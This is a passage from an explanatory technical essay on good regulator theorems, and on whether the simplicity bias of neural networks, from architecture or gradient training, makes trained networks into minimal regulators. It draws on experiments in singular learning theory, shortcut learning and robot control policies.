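These beliefs must also change consistently, meaning that the new belief never excludes a state that a person reasoning from the old belief and the sensor reading would still consider possible. Suppose a person knows that the heater is on and the room is between 20°C and 23°C. After one step of heating, the person can infer that it is between 21°C and 24°C. If the sensor reports "hot", only 24°C remains possible. The thermostat switches the heater off, and its new belief is "21 to 24", which includes 24°C but is less precise. Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting. If the sensor reports neither "hot" nor "cold", the person is left with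 21°C to 23°C, and the thermostat's belief of "20 to 23" includes all of these.

The observer also attributes a goal to each memory state, which is the set of system states that would count as success. According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when it has consistent beliefs about the system, at least one belief is non-empty, and every belief lies within the corresponding goal.

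The proof is short because both sides of this equivalence describe the same set. If the agent and system never leave the regulating set, the next belief includes every system state that can follow from the current belief, as consistency requires. The regulating set lies inside the good set, so each belief lies inside the goal. The same steps in reverse prove the converse.

### Why the agent needn't be optimal or minimal

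Unlike Conant and Ashby's proof, this proof does not depend on comparing the agent with a better one. The thermostat is a good regulator because it stays within the bounds, even though another might keep the room between 21°C and 22°C.

Unnecessary memory causes no difficulty either. If the thermostat also remembered whether it had last switched on during the day or at night, the observer could assign the same belief to both versions of "on". The setup assumes a deterministic agent, so the agent is already minimal in the sense of having no needless randomness. Virgo and colleagues say it would be straightforward to extend the result to machines that may do any of several things, as long as no probabilities are assigned to those possibilities. Extending it to probabilities is harder.

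The theorem also avoids some strong assumptions made in control theory. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) connected the models of control theory with beliefs of this kind, but its result requires a controller that stops responding to its input once regulation succeeds. The thermostat doesn't meet this requirement, because it must keep responding to the "hot" and "cold" signals to keep the room within bounds.

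However, an agent counts as successful only if it never leaves the good set. A regulator that fails once in a thousand steps on every run doesn't qualify, although the theorems about regret might apply to it.

### The doorstop

Virgo and colleagues' main example is a doorstop, which has one internal state, one action (staying where it is) and one possible observation. Its job is to keep a door open. The system includes the door and anything that might move it, such as the wind. The largest regulating set therefore contains every situation from which the door will stay open, and describing it might require a detailed account of future weather.

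Under the theorem, the doorstop can be interpreted as believing that the world is in one of these situations. This belief never changes, and never needs to, because each situation in the set leads to another in the set. It is consistent and true, but it would be the same whatever the wind was doing. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously. The same applies to Thobani's fixed putter and the other constant regulators.

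At the other extreme, they describe a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The beliefs that the theorem attributes to the detective should reflect real knowledge of the case, because they change with the evidence. Braitenberg's vehicles and many other artificial-life agents fall in between. If a vehicle's internal state is just its latest sensor reading, its belief can change with that reading but can't depend on anything it sensed earlier, except through the choice of regulating set.

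Virgo and colleagues therefore don't follow Conant and Ashby in advising designers to begin with a model, since nobody designs a doorstop that way.

### One agent, many models

The table gives two interpretations of the same thermostat, which differ only because the observer chose a different regulating set for each. The observer also decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, and what counts as success.

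Even the physics in the model can vary while the thermostat stays the same. Suppose the thermostat is in a smaller room, where the temperature changes by two degrees per step. Starting at 20°C, the temperature cycles through 20, 22, 24 and 22, so the thermostat is a good regulator there too. Under the theorem, it now has a model in which heating adds two degrees. The thermostat hasn't changed, so it can't contain information about which rate is correct.

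The same freedom exists when beliefs are probabilities. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, describe a machine that receives the results of coin tosses and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. An observer can interpret it as working out which of two biased coins is producing the tosses. If the coins land heads two-thirds and one-third of the time and are equally likely at first, a count of 3 means a probability of 8/9 for the first coin. But the machine's behaviour is just as consistent with coins that land heads three-quarters and one-quarter of the time, and the same count then means 27/28. The interpretation doesn't require a real coin either, because consistency depends only on the machine's own workings. If heads and tails alternated, the machine's beliefs would still be consistent, but they would be wrong.

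Not every interpretation is possible, though. The 2021 paper shows that a machine with finitely many states can have a non-trivial interpretation of this kind only if it cannot make some changes of state. Virgo and colleagues therefore say that the observer chooses the interpretation, but not arbitrarily, because the patterns that permit it are real properties of the system. They take this position from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

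### Can such a model distinguish one network from another?

If every successful agent has a model, then we learn nothing new by finding that a particular successful network has one. Thobani made a similar objection to earlier theorems. The authors reply that models can be more or less trivial. On this view, the useful question about a network is how much its beliefs depend on its internal state.

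In the thermostat example, the temperature has 2.25 bits of entropy over a full cycle of eight steps. Knowing whether the heater is on reduces this to 2 bits, so the thermostat's memory carries 0.25 bits of information about the temperature. A thermostat with a better sensor might also store the exact temperature. Its memory would then carry all 2.25 bits, but it would still switch the heater at the same points. The theorem applies equally to both thermostats, but their interpretation maps are very different.

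Another of Thobani's examples shows that a system can carry information about its environment without having a model of it. Waves on a beach alternate between high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws a rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. The rock then stays where it is. It also contains a natural clock, such as a regular pattern of radiation, and the height of every later wave can be worked out from the rock's position and clock together. If the good set includes everything, the rock is a good regulator, and an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about the waves that are precise, correct and constantly changing. But the rock does nothing with them, so by Thobani's standard it has no model.

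Virgo and colleagues would probably say that the rock lacks the detective's close involvement with its environment, in which success depends on feedback in both directions. But they don't define this involvement precisely or say how to measure it. They suggest future work could score interpretations numerically, or examine every possible boundary and goal instead of relying on one observer's choice.

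*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) offers a stricter test, which requires a machine's actions to be optimal for a specified goal, given the beliefs that the observer attributes to it. This would exclude many idle interpretations, but it brings back the optimality assumption that the 2025 theorem avoids.

### What follows for a trained network

Suppose a trained network with fixed weights always keeps the machine it controls within safe limits. An observer can then label each of the network's internal states with a set of possible machine states. If the machine starts in the regulating set, these labels will always be true, and they will change consistently as new observations arrive.

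This doesn't mean that the network calculates these beliefs or that its weights describe how the machine works. To construct the labels, the observer must already know how the machine responds to the network's actions. In the theorem by Richens and colleagues, that knowledge must come from the agent's choices, whereas here the observer can supply all of it.

Many networks also choose their actions at random and give every action some chance of being chosen. The extension to machines with several possible actions would cover such a network only if every action it might take kept the system in the regulating set. Since the network might take any action at any time, the theorem applies to it only on tasks that any behaviour would accomplish.

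### A model of the world or of the interaction

In the theorem, the beliefs only have to be consistent with actions the agent actually takes. In the thermostat's cycle, the heater is always on at 20°C. So the observer could attribute to the thermostat a model in which switching the heater off at 20°C makes the room freeze instantly, and the same beliefs would still be consistent.

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, make this point precise by distinguishing three kinds of model. A model of the environment predicts observations after any sequence of actions, and a model of the agent predicts its actions after any sequence of observations. A joint model predicts only the actions and observations that occur when this agent and this environment interact. For each kind, they define the smallest model that predicts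 as well as possible by grouping all histories that lead to the same predictions.

In one example, the environment has a hidden state of 0 or 1. One action resets the state at random and the other holds it fixed, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading of the state. If readings are right 90% of the time, the first reading after a reset gives a probability of 0.9 for the state it indicates. A second matching reading raises the probability to 0.988, and a third to 0.9986. An agent could hold the state for any number of steps, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states. But if a simple controller always resets after one or two holds, long runs of readings never occur, and the joint model has only five states.

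The researchers also define a restricted environment model, which makes predictions only for actions the controller might take and marks all others as unsupported. In the example, it has six states, and the sixth is for unsupported actions. They prove that one can always derive this restricted model from the joint model, whereas the full environment model may contain much more.

A network could therefore predict everything that happens during its normal operation without having a model of what other actions would do. Baltieri and colleagues leave the analysis of trained networks to future work, but their distinction affects how to interpret a compact world model found in one. If the evidence comes only from the network's usual behaviour, the model may describe that behaviour as much as the environment. Testing this requires actions that the network wouldn't normally take.

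## The view that gradient training supplies the simplicity

In the matching example with an irrelevant colour, 256 functions always match, and 16 of them ignore the colour. The repaired version of Conant and Ashby's theorem assumes that the regulator is one of those 16. A network has to become one of them through training, although the loss doesn't favour them over the other 240. Many machine learning researchers think that training strongly favours simple functions anyway, a tendency known as simplicity bias. If they are right, nobody needs to assume minimality, because training will bring networks close to it.

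The theorems can't settle whether gradient training supplies the simplicity, because they leave out the weights. Conant and Ashby describe a regulator by its probabilities p(R|S), and Richens and Everitt represent an agent's decision as a single variable in a causal diagram. Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems, have suggested that such theorems instead start by treating the agent as a parameterised function, meaning a function that a list of adjustable numbers determines. They argue that a theorem can reach conclusions about an agent's structure only if it assumes some structure. Wentworth's theorem assumes a little, since it splits the regulator into a part that stores a memory and a part that uses it, but a neural network has much more structure that a theorem could assume.

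### Why random weights give simple functions

Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same function. If someone picks the weights at random, the probability P(f) of getting a function f is the share of settings that produce it. The modern argument for simplicity bias dates from 2018, when Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied a general bound to this probability:

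P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

K(f) is the length in bits of a short description of f, and the constants a and b depend on the network's design but not on f. Ideally K would be the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces f. No algorithm can calculate that in general, so the researchers wrote f's outputs as a string and measured how much a standard compression method shortened it.

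The bound holds because likely functions can be given short descriptions. If we know the network's design and how the weights are drawn, we can give each function a code word, with shorter code words for more likely functions. A function with probability 1/1,024, for example, gets a code word of about 10 bits. The code word and a description of the network's design together fully describe the function. The description of the design is fairly short and has the same length for every function, so a function with no short description can't be likely.

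The bound shows only that if some functions are far more likely than others, the likely ones must be simple. It would still hold if all functions were equally likely, so it doesn't prove that networks are biased.

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the bias toward simple functions in a small network with seven on-off inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one on-off output. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. They found that a function's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank by frequency, and the formula that fitted the counts gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89. If the pattern continues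 to the rarest functions, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but the experiment could observe only the most common functions. These all had short descriptions, and changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference.

### Whether training finds the same functions

Nobody trains a large network by drawing random weights until some set fits the data, because that would take far too long. Training instead uses gradient descent, usually the stochastic form, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. The bias in random weights matters for trained networks only if, among the functions that fit the training data, this procedure finds each one about as often as random drawing would.

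Valle Pérez and colleagues found good agreement in their small network, with some scatter. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* One of their networks had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They trained it from a million random starts, each time on the same 10,000 images until it made no errors, and recorded how it labelled 100 new images. They treated each pattern of 100 labels as a separate function, giving about 10³⁰ possible functions. They used an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks to estimate how often random drawing would produce each pattern.

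The same few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. Their probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten, while the average function had a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The 913 functions found in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. The average error on new images was 1.88% for training and 1.61% for random drawing. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias is mostly present before training begins, and that the choice of optimiser (the particular version of gradient descent) has only a secondary effect.

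The comparison is less detailed than it looks from the numbers, because it identifies each function by its labels for only 100 images. Mingard and colleagues also found that a network's errors on different images were nearly independent, so much of the agreement may arise because both methods tend to mislabel the same few images. The team couldn't measure how often training finds a function that makes many errors, because this never happened in a million runs.

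### How strong the bias has to be

The number of functions with a description of K bits grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so nearly all functions are complex, and a bias towards simple functions has to offset this. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, argue that standard networks have just enough bias to cancel the growth. If each function has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, every level of complexity is about equally likely overall. With a slightly weaker bias, where the probability is proportional to 2^(−0.8K), functions of 100 bits are together about 65,000 times as likely as functions of 20 bits.

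They tested this with another network with seven on-off inputs, which had ten layers and used the tanh activation function. In such networks, a wider spread of initial weights weakens the bias towards simple functions. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half, and choosing among them at random does no better than chance on the other half. When the target function was simple, networks with a narrow spread of initial weights generalised well, and those with a wide spread did much worse.

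The networks with the weaker bias still favoured simple functions by most standards. Their simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the number of complex ones, and gradient descent didn't supply the extra bias needed. For both kinds of network, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained functions fairly well without simulating training. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity under random weights by the chance that functions at that level would fit the data.

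Suppose we apply a bias of 2⁻ᴷ to the colour example, using descriptions whose first bit indicates whether the function ignores colour. If it does, four more bits specify which of the two matching actions to take in each state. Otherwise, eight more bits are needed, one for each combination of state and colour. The 16 functions that ignore colour then have 5-bit descriptions, and the other 240 have 9-bit descriptions. The bias raises the chance of getting one of the 16 from 6% to 52%, which still leaves the regulator about as likely as not to depend on the colour. The 52% figure comes from one way of describing functions, and a short description may not be the kind of simplicity the theorem requires.

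### A gap between training and random drawing

Other experiments have given conflicting results on whether random drawing does as well as gradient descent. Random drawing did worse in an experiment by Peleg and Hein, which used at most 32 training examples. An experiment by Yang and colleagues used many more, and its result was more favourable to random drawing. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) notes this difference in the number of examples and therefore tests the range in between. The volume hypothesis is that, among all weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up more room.

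Their networks had 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each of which could be only +1 or −1. They used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how many of the weight settings that fit all the training images reached each level of accuracy on new images. For the smallest network, the table gives the most common accuracy among these settings and the average accuracy after gradient descent on all the training data at once. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing.

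| Data | Training images | Random drawing | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the network's architecture matters more as data increase. This fits the 2020 experiment, where random drawing did slightly better than training when there were 10,000 images. But the trend is clearer from 30 to 300 images than afterwards. With small-batch training, gradient descent's lead grew between 300 and 600 images in three of the six combinations of network and data. At 600 images, gradient descent was still 5 to 14 points ahead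 in every case, so it contributed something of its own. This comparison measured accuracy, not complexity, so it doesn't establish whether that contribution was extra simplicity.

### Singular learning theory

All these experiments count functions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory instead measures how precisely a network's weights must be set. It is a theory of Bayesian learning, which starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it with each training example. The result is again a posterior, but over the network's weights rather than a system's states.

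After n examples, the posterior probability of the region around a solution depends mainly on

nL + λ log n,

where L is the solution's average loss per example and λ is a number called the learning coefficient. The lower the total, the more probable the region. The term nL measures how badly the solution fits the data, and λ log n is a penalty for complexity that nobody has to add to the loss.

The penalty comes from the volume of the region. After n examples, weights whose average loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum have lost most of their probability, because their total loss is higher by more than 1. The volume of weights within that tolerance shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−λ), where λ is the learning coefficient, and its negative logarithm gives the penalty λ log n.

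For a single weight w, if the loss rises as w², the tolerable range is proportional to n^(−1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises only as w⁴, the range shrinks more slowly and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A solution is called degenerate if changing many of its weights, separately or together, has little effect on the loss. Such solutions have a small λ. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that simplicity in this theory means a smaller λ, not fewer parameters. The expected error on new data is also λ/n, so simpler solutions in this sense generalise better.

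Suppose one solution has a λ of 5 and another has a λ of 15 but a loss 0.02 lower. With 1,000 examples, the second solution gains 20 from its better fit and loses 69 from its greater complexity, so Bayesian learning favours the first. With 10,000 examples, the second gains 200 and loses 92, so it is favoured instead. The switch happens at about 4,200 examples. When solutions have the same loss, as all 256 functions do in the colour example, only λ matters. If one has a λ of 5 and another has a λ of 6, the first is about 10,000 times as probable after 10,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. *Patterning* (2026) relies on this property and says that λ determines which of several equally accurate algorithms the posterior favours.

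Singular learning theory derives a preference for simplicity from the learning process. The good regulator theorem needs a similar preference, but assumes it.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Bayesian learning compares all regions of weight space, whereas gradient descent follows a single path from its starting point and never visits most of them. It could end at a complex solution near that starting point, even if a simpler one with the same loss takes up a much larger region elsewhere.

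Earlier work identified conditions under which training would sample from the posterior, at least approximately. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), this would happen if the noise from using small batches had the right strength and were the same everywhere and in every direction. The noise in real networks generally isn't like this. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes how training with a constant step size moves towards an optimum and then bounces around near it. With suitable settings, the bouncing approximates the posterior around that optimum. This result gives little information about which optimum training reaches.

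Recent work has mostly accepted this local view. Researchers estimate a local learning coefficient at the weights that training has reached. To do this, they run gradient descent from that point with random noise added at each step. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes an extra term that keeps the weights near the starting point. If the solution is degenerate, the noise can move the weights far without raising the loss much.

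Researchers have estimated λ in large networks. It jumps at particular moments in training, and *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that such changes correspond to qualitative changes in what the network does. This is good evidence that λ measures something important about a trained network. But minimality requires that gradient descent tend to reach solutions with a small λ among those with equal loss, and the jumps could occur without that tendency.

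The link between singular learning theory and gradient training is still incomplete. *Math for AI safety* states that the theory holds exactly for Bayesian learning but not directly for stochastic gradient descent, though it adds that other work derives gradient descent and many related optimisers as approximations of one Bayesian rule. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) tries to narrow the gap by modelling long training runs as diffusion through a fractal landscape. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to agents trained by reward. It says that experiments have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but that the connection to the stages researchers see in ordinary training, including the training of transformers, is a conjecture.

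### Where the bias comes from

If the bias comes from gradient descent itself, we can expect it in any network trained that way, but if it comes from the architecture, designers could remove it without noticing. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) investigated the source of the bias by giving many kinds of network random weights, without any training. They measured the complexity of the resulting functions by how rapidly the output varied across the inputs, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how well it compressed.

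The results depended heavily on the activation function, the non-linear operation that each unit applies to its input. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, virtually all random networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or a sine wave, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Two common components, layer normalisation (which rescales the activity in each layer) and residual connections (which let activity bypass a layer), pushed networks towards simpler functions. Multiplying internal signals together, as transformers do, had the opposite effect. The number of units per layer made no difference.

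Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. Gradient descent could train it, but the trained network was practically useless on new data. Simplicity bias therefore comes from components that researchers kept because they worked, and is not a property of neural networks in general.

Differences in architecture also help explain an apparent disagreement about initial weights. Mingard and colleagues made their tanh networks generalise worse by starting them with more widely spread weights, which suggests that the starting point is decisive. Teney and colleagues started a network with a simplicity-biased architecture from a complex function, and training didn't lead to a complex solution. But ReLU networks have a fixed level of complexity whatever the size of their weights, and tanh networks don't. The starting weights can therefore matter much more in one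 architecture than in another.

The optimiser could still contribute. Teney and colleagues note that gradient descent can reach complex functions that random drawing would almost never find. In the experiments by Pakman and colleagues, the advantage of gradient descent evidently didn't depend on the noise from small batches, because training on all the data at once did better in 16 of 18 comparisons. Mingard and colleagues expect the optimiser's biases to be important in large systems such as GPT-4.

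Designers can also deliberately add a preference for simplicity. Many training procedures penalise large weights, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the overall size of the weights already very strongly favours functions with short programs. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a training objective for transformers that explicitly includes description length. With such a penalty, the network is trained for simplicity as well as performance, so minimality is partly a design choice. Even then, gradient descent may not find the minimum of the combined objective.

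### Transformers and functions that are too simple

Some components of a transformer favor simplicity and others favor complexity, so its overall bias isn't obvious from the design. Teney and colleagues tested GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with random weights instead of trained ones. They had it generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), drawing new weights for each sequence. The sequences were fairly simple and repetitive. Changing the activation function to ReLU made them simpler, and changing it to tanh made them more complex, as in the smaller networks.

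Trained transformers show a similar tendency. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites findings that deep transformers typically learn effects that depend on few inputs before those that depend on many, and adds that larger models seem to have a stronger simplicity bias than small ones. Such a bias could make a network too simple for its task. In the 2025 experiments by Mingard and colleagues, the networks with a strong bias usually learned a function simpler than the target. These networks fitted the training examples perfectly but made errors on the rest.

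An experiment in *Neural Redshift* shows how a bias towards simplicity can affect which information a network uses. The inputs were pictures of handwritten digits beside a coloured band, and in training both the digit and the colour predicted the right answer. Networks with the strongest bias relied on the colour, because it had the simpler relationship to the answer. Networks with a moderate bias did best at using the digit. When the researchers later broke the link between colour and answer, the simplest function, which relied on the colour, no longer predicted the answer.

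The best amount of simplicity bias depends on the task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used training to find better activation functions for particular tasks. For image classification, the best activation functions were nearly identical to ReLU and its close relative GeLU. For several other tasks, the best ones biased networks towards more complex functions.

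Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, did something similar for transformers. They replaced the main non-linear operations with flexible curves, adjusted these on held-out data, then fixed them and trained new networks from scratch. On adding four-digit numbers and on nested arithmetic, the modified transformers learned two to three times as fast as standard ones. On nested arithmetic, standard transformers fitted the training data perfectly but made errors on new examples, which the modified ones mostly avoided. Most of these gains disappeared when the researchers used a design tuned for one such task on another. On English text and computer code, the gains were small but carried over better. Standard transformers thus seem to have biases that suit language fairly well and arithmetic badly, although the study didn't measure how much of this is due to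 simplicity.

Parity is a particularly hard task for a network with a simplicity bias. The network must determine whether an odd number of certain inputs are on, and ignoring even one of them reduces accuracy to chance. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares transformers with simpler networks on noisy versions of this task. It describes another 2026 study in which the transformers' simplicity bias was so extreme that researchers could construct noisy data sets from which the transformers failed to learn. A transformer that fails in this way may be very simple, but it isn't optimal, so Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't apply to it.

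## Whether a simple function is a minimal regulator

Networks may favour functions with short descriptions, but having a short description is different from avoiding needless randomness, which Conant and Ashby's theorem requires. It is also different from using minimal memory, which *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* and one of Nayebi's corollaries require. A very small task is enough to show that all three properties are distinct.

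### Copying the input

Suppose the observation X consists of two independent binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One is the state S and the other is irrelevant. The regulator has four actions, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and an action succeeds if its first digit equals S. Each state therefore has two equally good actions. The table compares three regulators that always succeed, with noise and information in bits.

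| Regulator | Noise in the action, given S | Information kept from X | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 1 | 2 | Output X |
| State, then 0 | 0 | 1 | Output the state, then 0 |
| State, then a coin toss | 1 | 1 | Output the state, then toss a coin |

The copier is optimal, its output is a fixed function of its input, and its description could hardly be shorter. But it keeps 2 bits when 1 would be enough. Its action also isn't a function of S, because in state 0 it sometimes takes action 00 and sometimes 01. Conant and Ashby's theorem therefore excludes it from the simplest optimal regulators. The theorem also excludes the coin-tosser because it acts randomly, even though it keeps nothing unnecessary from X.

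A regulator that satisfies the theorem can also have a very long description. Suppose the state has ten binary digits instead of one, so there are 1,024 states, each with two good actions that differ only in the last digit. A regulator could use an arbitrary but fixed last digit for each state. Its action would depend only on the state, with no noise, but describing it would usually take about 1,024 bits, one for each arbitrary choice. The instruction for copying X is still only two words long. A bias towards short descriptions would therefore rank the copier above nearly all the regulators that the theorem allows.

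A bias towards simple functions might not favour the regulator that copies both input digits over the minimal regulator, which copies the relevant digit and always ends with 0, since both have short descriptions. Which is simpler for a network depends on the network's design. If it has one weight from each input digit to each output digit, copying both digits needs two non-zero weights and ignoring the irrelevant digit needs only one, so a penalty on large weights favours the minimal regulator. If it has residual connections that carry the input straight to the output, copying both digits may need no learning, while the minimal regulator has to cancel the irrelevant digit.

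The same conflict arises for memory. In the example with observations a, b, c and d, storing the observation itself takes half a bit more than the smallest sufficient memory, but "store everything" is a shorter instruction than a list of which observations to merge.

### A regulator theorem about description length

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, builds a regulator theorem on description length from the start. The world W and the regulator R are computer programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. K(W) and K(R) are the lengths in bits of their shortest descriptions, and K(W,R) is the length of the shortest description of both together. The information they share is

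M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R).

If this quantity is positive, someone who already has the regulator's program needs fewer bits to describe the world than someone without it. Ruffini counts any such regulator as containing a model, even if it has no replica of the world inside it. An ordinary on/off thermostat qualifies because its rule reflects that heating raises the temperature.

The measure of success, Δ, is the number of bits by which the regulator shortens the description of the world's output, compared with the same world when the regulator is switched off. Ruffini assumes that a pair of programs becomes half as probable with each extra bit in its joint description. The probability of any particular pair, given the output, is then at most

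C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant. If Δ is 100 and the two programs share 90 bits, the bound is about a thousandth of what it would be if they shared 100.

Ruffini concludes that a highly successful regulator is exponentially unlikely to share little information with its world, but the bound behind this conclusion applies to each pair of world and regulator separately. Suppose a door swings in the wind, and describing its movements takes 1,000 bits. A doorstop holds it still, so Δ is about 1,000. If the doorstop's program takes 10 bits, it can share only about 10 bits with the world, and the bound for that pair is roughly 2^(−990). However, there are about 2^1000 possible records of the door's movements, each belonging to a different world in which the same doorstop would work, so the combined probability of these pairs need not be small.

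The doorstop also shows that a regulator with a short description can contain only a small model. The information it shares with the world, M(W:R), can be at most about K(R), the length of its shortest description. If a training procedure strongly favours short programs and a short program is good enough, the result may contain very little information about the world.

### Shortcuts

Machine learning researchers call a feature of the input a shortcut if it predicts the right answer in training but isn't what the answer depends on. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) designed data to test how far networks rely on the simplest available feature. Each input had 50 features, any one of which was enough to tell two classes apart. A single threshold separated the classes on one feature. On each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five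 bands, so separating them took four thresholds.

The researchers then shuffled some features' values across the test examples to see which features the trained networks used. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the others had no effect, even in a version with 249 complex features. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one.

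A version with pictures gave the same result. Each picture showed a handwritten digit above a vehicle, always 0 above a car and 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks trained on 50,000 of these pictures relied entirely on the digit. One of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

Suppose the vehicle is the state S that a regulator has to respond to. In the training pictures, the digit is a function of S. A network that follows the digit therefore succeeds every time, has no noise given S and needs to keep only one bit. It can be minimal in all three senses, and its action is a function of S, as the theorem predicts. But because it ignores the vehicle, it will fail when a 0 appears above a truck. The theorem's conclusion holds only for the probabilities under which the regulator was optimal. Nayebi's theorems have the same limit, as Nayebi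 acknowledges, because they don't imply that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

Simplicity bias can also prevent a network from being optimal in its training conditions. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, the simplest feature could predict only 95% of the answers, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got 94% to 95% of the test examples right. They got at least 98% of the training examples right, apparently by memorising many of the exceptions instead of learning a better rule. Neither ensembles (groups of networks that vote) nor training on deliberately altered inputs removed the bias in these data sets.

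### Robots that follow the camera

The shortcut was unusually clear-cut in these artificial data sets. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour in large networks that control robot arms. These networks are much closer to Conant and Ashby's regulators than an image classifier is. Each receives camera images and a written instruction, and its output moves the arm. Three of the networks had been trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. When asked to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated kitchen scene, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection.

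Xing and colleagues reproduced the problem with a real robot arm and π0, a large robot-control network already trained on a lot of robot data. They trained it further on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position and instruction. They then gave it the instruction from one set with the camera position from the other. It often carried out the task associated with the camera position, and it succeeded at the requested task only 20% of the time.

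Their explanation starts from how the data were collected. Suppose two sets of recordings have no camera positions or tasks in common. Even if position and task are independent within each set, knowing the position reveals which set a recording comes from, and this narrows down the task. Xing and colleagues measure the connection by the mutual information between position and task, divided by the average of their entropies. For two sets of equal size, this is

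4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of position and task within both sets. With one position and one task per set, C is 0 and the measure is 1, so the camera position is as informative as the instruction. With four equally likely positions and four equally likely tasks in each set, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. The position still provides one bit about the task, but the instruction is now worth three.

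The formula suggests connecting the sets as a remedy. The researchers added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both camera positions. The success rate on the mismatched combinations rose from 20% to 75%. The arm's reliance on the shortcut, as scored by people, fell from 0.6 to 0.

This supports the main reply to the argument from shortcuts, which is that shortcuts work only when training is too uniform. If tasks vary enough, every shortcut eventually fails, and a model of the system may become the shortest description of good behaviour. But some kinds of variety can create new shortcuts. In a simulated experiment with a smaller network, Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. Success on new combinations dropped to zero because the position identified the task exactly.

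### How much data it takes to abandon a shortcut

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict when a network will switch from a shortcut to a better rule. They assume it behaves as if it were minimising

description length of the rule + N × extra bits per example,

where N is the number of training examples. The extra bits measure how much worse the rule's predictions are than the best possible ones.

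For example, suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per example, while a rule based on shape takes 1,000 bits and needs only 0.1. The colour rule has the lower total until N reaches 2,250, after which the shape rule does. A third rule takes 10,000 bits because it lists many arbitrary watermarks, but it predicts as well as possible and so needs no extra bits. It has the lowest total beyond 90,000 examples.

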